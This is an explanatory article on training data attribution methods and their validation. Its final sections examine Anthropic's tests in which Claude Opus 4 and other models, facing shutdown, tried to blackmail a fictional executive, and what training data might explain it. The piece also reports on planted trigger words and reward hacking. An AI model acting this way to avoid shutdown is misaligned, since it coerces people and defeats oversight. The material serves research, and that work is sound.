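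Disclosure doesn't steadily improve either. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, Islam and Zaman counted 28 criteria newly met and 38 no longer met. A criterion counts as no longer met when nothing published clearly applies to the newer model, even if the developer hasn't withdrawn any document. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportion of each, but later ones gave only broader descriptions. An outsider who assumes that the old proportions still hold could attribute a disposition to data that the new model was never trained on.

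The audit covers only pretraining. For sycophancy, post-training data matters at least as much, because most of the lineages acquired their final pattern during post-training. Even open projects leave gaps in their checkpoints. For example, outsiders can see only part of K2-Horizon's final stage.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one by March 2026. The European Commission was not due to gain enforcement powers until later that year. Four of five summaries from other developers met the paper's standard, including those from small open-source teams. A good summary would help an outsider list candidate sources, but they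 would still need the documents themselves to search for text or fingerprint a dataset.

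## Testing an attribution against known causes

A list of influential training examples can look convincing and still be wrong. Anyone with the data and enough compute for some retraining can check it. They can remove the listed examples and retrain, compare the attribution method's predictions with the behaviour of newly trained models, and test whether a method that uses less compute does as well. They can also repeat the work with other random seeds, or plant a known cause in the training data and see whether the method finds it.

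### Removal and prediction

The most direct check is to retrain twice, once without the highest-ranked examples and once without a random set of the same size. If the behaviour falls equally both times, the ranking was no better than chance. EleutherAI's ranking of bad career advice passed this test, since removing a random fifth of the examples changed almost nothing. If neither removal has an effect, the method may have picked the wrong examples, or similar examples left in the data may still be producing the behaviour.

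Removal tests only the top of a ranking, whereas the linear datamodelling score (LDS) tests all of a method's scores. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines the LDS using random subsets of the training data, all the same size. The sum of a method's scores for the examples in a subset is its prediction of the output of a model trained on that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues estimate that the test requires training 100 to 500 models.

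Because the LDS compares only the order of the predicted and actual results, an attribution can get a perfect score and still be far off about the size of an effect. Suppose, for simplicity, that subsets can differ in size, and take the chatbot that flattered in 5% of tests with neither dataset, 28% with B, 30% with A and 33% with both. Attribution scores of 15 for A and 13 for B predict 0, 13, 15 and 28. The order is right, so the LDS is 1, but removing A from the full mixture lowers flattery by only 5 points, not the predicted 15. The LDS would also be 1 if the true rates were 5%, 6%, 7% and 33%, and removing A would lower flattery by 27 points.

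In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) point out that methods that add up fixed scores miss such dependencies. They built a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, some redundant and some useful only in combination. After 1,024 training runs, a datamodel that allowed for interactions had 89% less squared error than a linear one.

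A good method can also get a low LDS because training is noisy. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the ordinary correlation, and rank correlation behaves similarly:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of models trained on each subset. λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. The table shows roughly what a perfect method would score at the median values of λ.

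| Model | λ | One model per subset | Five models per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, answering questions about text | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 small, predicting Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

An LDS of 0.4 from single models could therefore be close to the best possible for the image classifier, but would be poor for BERT. Vary and colleagues estimate λ from as few as two models per subset and correct for it. They needed two to five times fewer training runs to reproduce the usual five-model score with the same accuracy.

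Random scores also provide a useful baseline. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained two simulated robots by reinforcement learning. Random scores had an LDS of −0.03 on one robot and −0.06 on the other, TracIn had 0.06 and 0.14, and their own method had 0.19 and 0.22. TracIn's margin of error on the first robot was 0.10, so it may have been no better than random there. The retrained robots also collected new data, as they would in practice. Accounting for this in the estimates made almost no difference, but the test covered only two rounds of training, which gave the changed data little time to have an effect.

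### Simple methods as competitors

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared gradient methods with less compute-intensive alternatives on three practical tasks. One alternative, BM25, is a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query. Another, representation similarity, compares a model's internal activations on two texts.

The first task was to choose training data for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B for three exams. Two gradient methods that used eleven times as much computing power did no better than the average random selection on any of them. On MMLU, random selection averaged 60.2%, the gradient methods scored 58.4% and 60.0%, and a variant of representation similarity scored 62.4%. Three random selections ranged from 59.4% to 60.9%, so small differences mean little.

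The second task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the researchers added safe refusals of harmful requests. The table gives some results for Llama 3.2 1B on a scale where 1 is perfect. WildGuard, the classifier for harmful text, doesn't depend on the model.

| Method | Ordinary conversations only | Refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
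| Representation similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS, a gradient method | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |

A refusal shares its subject and much of its wording with an unsafe answer. The gradient methods misclassified many refusals as unsafe examples, so part of their earlier success probably came from detecting the subject. However, this test measures whether methods find text labelled unsafe, not whether that text caused the model's behaviour. EleutherAI's results with bad career advice showed that the method that best detects harmful text isn't necessarily the best at finding the text that causes harmful behaviour.

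The third job was finding the evidence for a fact. BM25 had done well in earlier benchmarks because the right documents usually contain the same names as the question. Jiao and colleagues swapped names in the evidence, for example Google for Microsoft, so that shared words no longer identified the right documents. BM25 then found 24% to 31% of the evidence in its top 50 results, while the best gradient method found 50% to 63%. On the largest model, though, representation similarity did as well as the best gradient method. No method was best at all three jobs.

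### Planted facts

An investigator who plants a cause in the training data knows the correct answer and can check an attribution against it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents that state it.

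This let the researchers vary redundancy. When each function had one document, TRAK ranked the right one first about 90% of the time. When each had fifty documents, fewer than 10% of the right ones were among TRAK's top fifty. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that imitated the test questions but described irrelevant functions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. BM25 performed well throughout, because the functions had distinctive names.

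A well-learned token has almost no gradient, which is part of the trouble. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the usual training loss multiplies its gradient by 1 − p, so a token predicted with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its gradient. The few tokens that state the fact then count for little next to the rest of the document. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with fifty documents per fact, a simple gradient method with these changes found 100% of the correct documents, up from 1%.

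The new scores are no longer based on the loss that trained the model, so retraining is needed to show whether they find causes. On an existing benchmark of real facts, the researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained with eight seeds. Factual accuracy dropped by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the new gradients. Counting only the top tokens made much less difference on this benchmark than it had with the invented facts.

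### A trigger word planted in reinforcement learning

A fact usually has documents that state it, but a habit learned in reinforcement learning may not. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (a rollout is an answer the model generates during training), Nautiyal (2026) planted such a habit and released the test as BehaviorTrace.

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, first had a supervised warm-up of 200 steps on ten examples linking the made-up word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT". It then had 1,000 steps of GRPO, which here sampled four answers to each prompt and judged each against the other three. During the first 200 GRPO steps, about half the answers were eligible for a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. The answers that earned the bonus are the planted cause. Nautiyal measured the habit by giving the model 20 test prompts containing "frobnitz" and calculating the share it answered with QZXBT.

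The evidence that these answers cause the habit comes from a closely matched earlier setup, in which the bonus was available throughout training. Retraining without the boosted answers lowered the rate by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while removing an equal number of other answers at random had no effect. With 20 prompts, a drop of 0.15 is only three prompts, but the rate fell on all three seeds. The warm-up also contributed, since on the first seed the model still produced QZXBT about 65% of the time without the boosted answers.

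### Gradient size, fluency and luck

In the main experiment, Nautiyal ranked the answers by how well the gradient of their training step matched the gradient of producing QZXBT. The table shows precision, the share of the top n answers that were boosted, where n is the total number of boosted answers.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
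| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |

The first three methods did roughly four to five times as well as random ranking. But so did ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT and came first on two of the three seeds.

This happens because GRPO weights each answer by comparing its reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt. If all four answers earn a reward of 0, none is better than the others, so the prompt doesn't change the model. If one answer earns a bonus of 8, GRPO subtracts the average of 2 and divides by the standard deviation of about 3.5. The boosted answer then gets a weight of 1.7 and the others get −0.6 each, so the prompt does change the model. The steps that contain boosted answers are therefore nearly the same as the steps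 that change the model, and an attribution method could achieve high precision by detecting either.

Among the early steps that did change the model, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. Because all the answers in a step shared one gradient, even a perfect ranking of the steps would have beaten chance by only about 0.11.

Nautiyal therefore also scored answers individually. The training logs didn't contain the answers' text, so Nautiyal generated new ones from a checkpoint at step 100. A method's score is how often it ranked an answer with QZXBT above one without it, and guessing would score 0.5. On seed 2, gradient similarity scored 0.67 and fluency (the average log-probability of an answer's tokens) scored 0.72.

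By step 100, between 82% and 93% of answers contained QZXBT, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. Any score that is higher for typical text will therefore appear to detect the trigger word. The next table shows the results after Nautiyal subtracted the part of each score that was predictable from fluency and used a target designed to cancel out fluency.

| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
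|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Seed 1 alone suggests that direction identifies the answers and size doesn't, but seed 0 suggests the opposite. When Nautiyal generated fresh answers from the same seed 1 checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is compatible with guessing. A lucky sample is therefore a third rival explanation for any single positive result. The usual margin of error doesn't rule out a lucky sample, because it describes only the answers already collected. No seed met the standard for success Nautiyal had set in advance.

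### The signal in single tokens

One result did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone with a target made from QZXBT as it occurs in real answers. The similarity was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With a target that placed QZXBT artificially at the start of a reply, the similarity was −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11.

This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens and the rest of the text obscures it. But both gradients come from producing the same word in similar contexts, so some similarity is unsurprising. The similarity doesn't show that the method could pick out the boosted answers, and Nautiyal presents it as a lead, not a validated method. Flattery may also be spread through a whole reply, with no single token to look for.

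One independent researcher did the study on one small model with one RL method, and put only one gradient method through the fluency controls. The habit needed a supervised warm-up, and Nautiyal concentrated the cause in a short period so that there would be something to find. The link between the bonus and gradient size also depends on how GRPO scales rewards, and may be weaker in PPO or DPO. The study is evidence that a single run can give a convincing wrong answer even with careful controls, but it doesn't show that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally.

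### A checklist

Nautiyal's own list of controls covers gradient methods in RL. With the other tests, a broader list would be:

- Retrain without the named data and without an equal random set, using several seeds for each.
- If the scores are supposed to predict effects, test them on unseen subsets. Compare the sizes of the effects as well as their order, and state how many models each subset had.
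- Compare the method with random scores, word matching, a classifier, fluency and gradient size.
- Include look-alikes that share the subject or style of the suspected data but shouldn't have its effect.
- Repeat the analysis on new training runs and on new samples of answers.
- Check that the calculation covers the relevant parameters. An early version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536, which left out the trigger word completely.
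- Plant a known cause, in many documents as well as in a few.

### Why a planted cause is an easier case

Planted causes tend to be easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the originals. Differences in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, such as baking or risky investments. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these traces, though it sometimes made the planted behaviour harder to learn. *How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests testing whether a classifier can tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's. If the alteration is perfectly natural, the classifier will be right only half the time.

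A planted cause is a weak test of an attribution method if a text search can find it or if nothing else in the corpus resembles it. QZXBT is a made-up word, so a simple text search finds nearly all the boosted answers, as Nautiyal acknowledges. A less conspicuous cause can still have the second problem. Suppose a method merely scores how much a text is about deceptive AI. If an investigator hid some stories about rogue AI among recipes and football reports, the method would find every one. If the corpus also held essays warning about rogue AI, which share the stories' subject, vocabulary and often plot, the method would give them high scores too, even if only the stories had affected the model. The planted test can't detect this fault because it has no second source that the method could confuse with the stories.

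Heidari and colleagues came closer by planting groups of data that could replace one another. But they included or left out each group separately across their training runs, so the groups were redundant but not collinear. To test whether a method can separate natural sources, an investigator would have to plant two similar sources that nearly always occur together, and measure their true effects by training other models on each source alone. Success would still be good evidence only for sources about as easy to tell apart as the planted pair.

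## How Anthropic explained Claude's blackmail in tests

Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in tests in 2025. Nobody had deliberately trained it to do this, so we can't check an explanation against a known cause. Palat describes the best-known scenario in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Claude had access to the email of a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The messages showed that the company was about to shut Claude down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude tried to blackmail him in up to 96% of runs.

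Anthropic's original study, *Agentic Misalignment*, explains that the researchers deliberately closed off the ethical ways for a model to reach its goal. They knew of no model that had blackmailed anyone in real use. The 96% blackmail rate therefore measures Claude's disposition under extreme pressure, not how often it blackmails people in practice.

Models from other companies also resorted to blackmail. Fortune (2025) reports rates of 96% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. This makes a cause specific to Anthropic, such as a mistake in one of its rewards, less likely. But the developers train on much the same web text, use RL on similar tasks and probably all built their safety training mainly around chat, so the comparison can't distinguish between those three sources.

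### Three candidate explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post from Anthropic, began with three hypotheses:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding such conduct.
- The conduct was a bad generalisation from other training, such as training in coding and other capabilities.
- The safety training had a gap, and in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

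Anthropic now thinks the third possible cause is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, but in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with tools.

The third hypothesis is that pretraining made blackmail likely and safety training failed to prevent it. A developer can test whether missing training mattered by adding it and seeing whether the blackmail stops, but testing whether something in the pretraining text mattered requires removing that text and training again. Kutasov and colleagues ran the first kind of test many times but never removed any pretraining text.

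### What the experiments rule out

Their simplest experiment changed only the AI's name in a related test, in which the AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when the scenario called the AI Claude, but much less often than when it used another, randomly chosen name. If safety training had been rewarding such conduct, one would expect more misbehavior under the name Claude, because that training shapes the character called Claude. The result is weaker evidence against the second hypothesis, since safety training could also be suppressing a habit that came from coding exercises.

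The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of example answers. The table shows the average misconduct rate across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
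| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A shortage of examples of good conduct can't be the whole explanation, because adding about 10,000 of them lowered the rate by only 7 percentage points. The reasoning in the answers accounted for most of the improvement. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only comments on it, so this training looks very different from the tests. Its success also depended on a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

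The researchers also tried choosing the examples with the preference model, the program that scored Claude's answers during RL, but this did worse than the plain refusals. They suspect that the preference model misjudged such situations. Such misjudgement is consistent with a gap in the safety training, but it complicates the conclusion because the first hypothesis would also predict it.

Other experiments changed the data used to train the model before chat fine-tuning. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI characters significantly reduced misconduct, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Fine-tuning was the same in each comparison, so it can't account for the difference.

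These results show that the model's expectations before fine-tuning affect how often it resorts to blackmail, but not which feature of the stories helped, because the comparison model in the first experiment was trained on no extra documents. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure either. Many of their later stories showed characters handling stress and criticism in a healthy way, but the researchers think any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

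### Improvement over a whole stage

To test whether the gains would last, the researchers trained four versions of a smaller Claude model further with RL, three of which had already been trained on the constitution documents. All four became better aligned, and the versions that were better aligned at the start kept their lead. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public account, also describes a scaled-down run of post-training that concentrated on alignment data, in which misconduct fell only slightly and levelled off early.

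The evidence doesn't fully support Kutasov and colleagues' inference that neither of the first two hypotheses is the source of the problem. They ran RL only on environments that target harmlessness, because these were the most likely to reduce misconduct. The second hypothesis is about the rest of training, including RL on capabilities, which this experiment left out.

A training stage can also improve a model overall while part of it does harm. Suppose harmlessness exercises lower the blackmail rate by 20 points and coding exercises raise it by 15. The whole stage lowers the rate by 5, and only training with and without the coding exercises would reveal the increase they cause. Kutasov and colleagues describe such comparisons as a normal way to check a suspect environment, but the RL runs they report vary the starting model or the safety environments, not the capability environments.

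Earlier work by the Anthropic researcher MacDiarmid and colleagues gives a reason to take the second hypothesis seriously. As summarised in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the work examined emergent misalignment linked to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring rule. Standard safety training made the researchers' model behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted when the model carried out tasks. Claude's blackmail shows the same pattern, so we can't use the pattern to determine whether the source was pretraining or RL.

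The best evidence for the gap comes from an experiment that changed the format of harmlessness exercises written as simple chats. The researchers left the users' requests unchanged but added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools, which the model never needed. Mixing in these exercises made misconduct fall somewhat faster during RL. One would expect this if safety training in plain chat didn't carry over fully to a model with tools, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the instructions.

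### From pretraining to stories about evil AI

A separate claim attracted most of the public attention. In one sentence of the technical post, Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". Anthropic's public account traces the behaviour to the pretrained model and doesn't mention stories about evil AI. According to Palat, however, the company wrote on X that it believed "the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil".

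The statement on X is broader than the sentence in the post. It covers any internet text that portrays AI as evil, which could include forum threads and essays as well as fiction. It also explains the blackmail itself, whereas the post explains the model's expectations of AIs in general.

Headline writers then dropped the remaining caution. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), although the article itself calls the explanation plausible and expresses doubt that it is complete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company considers the behaviour "primarily the result" of training on such text. The word "Traces" in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* suggests that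 somebody followed the behaviour back to particular text.

Nobody had done that. Every experiment in the post started from a pretrained model, so the baseline in every comparison had already been trained on whatever stories about evil AI the corpus contained.

Stories about kind AI characters reduced the blackmail, but we can't tell from this where the habit came from. The stories could have worked whether Claude learned it from novels about rogue AI, essays on AI risk, thrillers in which people blackmail each other, or RL on coding tasks.

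The model's written reasoning does little to show where the behavior came from. In one example from the post, the scenario gave the model the goal of serving American interests, and the model reasoned that it had to prevent its shutdown to keep serving them. That reasoning could come from science fiction plots or equally from a habit of pursuing assigned goals too hard, which training on difficult tasks might encourage.

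Fiction about people is a serious alternative explanation. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which all the characters were human. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model did the same in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave such advice in 0.9% of conversations in which the user became rude.

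The same study found that a model picks up habits more readily from characters who resemble its usual helpful persona. A loyal employee who turns to blackmail might therefore influence Claude more than a cold machine like HAL 9000, unless being an AI matters more to the resemblance than being helpful. The experiments fine-tuned models on artificial stories, so they show only that human characters could be a source of Claude's blackmail.

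### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues ran the missing experiment by pretraining models on different amounts of text about AI. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI. For two others, they kept that text and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, divided into two sets. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first set but not those in the second.

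| Pretraining text | Bad choices, covered situations | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These figures are for base models, so safety training and RL can't explain the differences. The models also have the same size and architecture and were trained on nearly the same amount of text. This is good evidence that training a model on text about AI can change how it acts when told that it is an AI.

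The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and it removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals of intelligent machines. Because it removed news reports, research papers, warnings about AI risk and novels together, the drops of 14 and 18 points can't be attributed to fiction in particular. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* likewise names both safety discussions and depictions of malicious AI as possible influences. A factorial experiment that removed the fiction and the warnings separately and together would begin to show how much each contributes.

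Adding more text about bad AI raised the rate by 6 points in the situations the documents covered and did not raise it elsewhere. This effect is much smaller than the headlines would suggest, perhaps because the unfiltered corpus already contained plenty of such text.

After identical SFT and DPO, the model given extra bad examples made bad choices less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. When they added such documents later in pretraining, some models remained worse after post-training. Whether these documents make a finished model better or worse may therefore depend on when the model reads them. Each condition had only one training run, and the models were too small for realistic tests with tools, so these rates cannot be applied to Claude's blackmail.

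Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, varied a different kind of text. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and gave them all the same post-training. Some models were also trained on short first-person comments, based on a written constitution, in about a tenth of the documents. Models that saw the comments throughout pretraining made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar dilemmas about AI. Models that saw them only at the end didn't improve, and the two groups differed by 19 points. A model that learned nothing from the documents rated harmful didn't improve either. Harmful text in general may therefore affect choices in such dilemmas less than text about AI does, though the two studies used different models and questions.

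### How easily later training overrides reading

Text a model reads before fine-tuning can also determine what it learns from fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they have read different documents about the principles they should follow. The third hypothesis requires this kind of influence.

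The influence can be fragile, however. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a large open model on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions where the charter and profit favoured the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally when asked about it.

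A small amount of later training can therefore outweigh earlier training on a large amount of text. This makes it harder to rule out Claude's post-training as a cause of the blackmail without checking its parts, because a few bad examples or rewards might be enough to affect the model's behavior.

Baines and colleagues also replaced the supervised examples with RL in another model that didn't reason before answering. The advantage from having read about the charter shrank from 34% to 8%. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that the effect of its documents survives RL, because the two kinds of RL rewarded different things. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, while the dispatch exercises gave the model no reason to prefer the charter to profit. Anthropic's result shows only that the benefit lasts when later training supports it.

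### Does a developer need the origin?

Anthropic fixed the measured behaviour without establishing where it came from. It reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this evaluation. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that finding the origin might not have changed the remedy. In their experiment, removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples worked much better.

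Trial and error is also getting faster. In an experiment Anthropic describes, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of correcting alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had nearly matched the alignment scores of the production models, and the best solution used just over 2,000 training examples. A developer who can test fixes this quickly has less reason to investigate causes.

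Another option is to predict misalignment before training. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an AI reads a fine-tuning dataset and estimates the chance that training on it will produce each kind of misalignment. Filtering real data with these forecasts usually improved alignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

The case for finding the origin is that researchers can reuse the explanation. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that a ranking of documents applies only to the training run it was made for. If researchers can work out which property of the documents mattered, they can look for it in new data. Matlin and colleagues distinguish several questions that need separate evidence, including which data contributed, what might explain the contribution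 and whether changing the data helps. They warn that a successful change doesn't confirm the explanation behind it. By that standard, Anthropic has good evidence that its remedies help but only a hypothesis about which text contributed.

Their main example shows how an explanation can improve an intervention. Earlier researchers wanted to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The researchers then found that the document scores combined several things, including common function words and isolated tokens in harmless text. Suppressing only the passages that mattered, about 2% of the tokens, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, and the model stayed fluent.

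Matlin and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle the dispute, because nobody had checked whether the property carried over to a new corpus or whether a simple toxicity classifier would have done as well with less compute. They present no experiments of their own, but they say they would be wrong if selection rules found through attribution can't do better on new data than rules that take less compute, counting the compute used for attribution.

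For Claude, the answer depends partly on which hypothesis is true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios much like the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. If the behavior came from old text in the corpus, training on stories and ethical reasoning may be enough to counter it. If capability training contributed, each new set of training exercises could bring the problem back in a form that existing tests don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it, and in that case a developer would need to know which environments were responsible.
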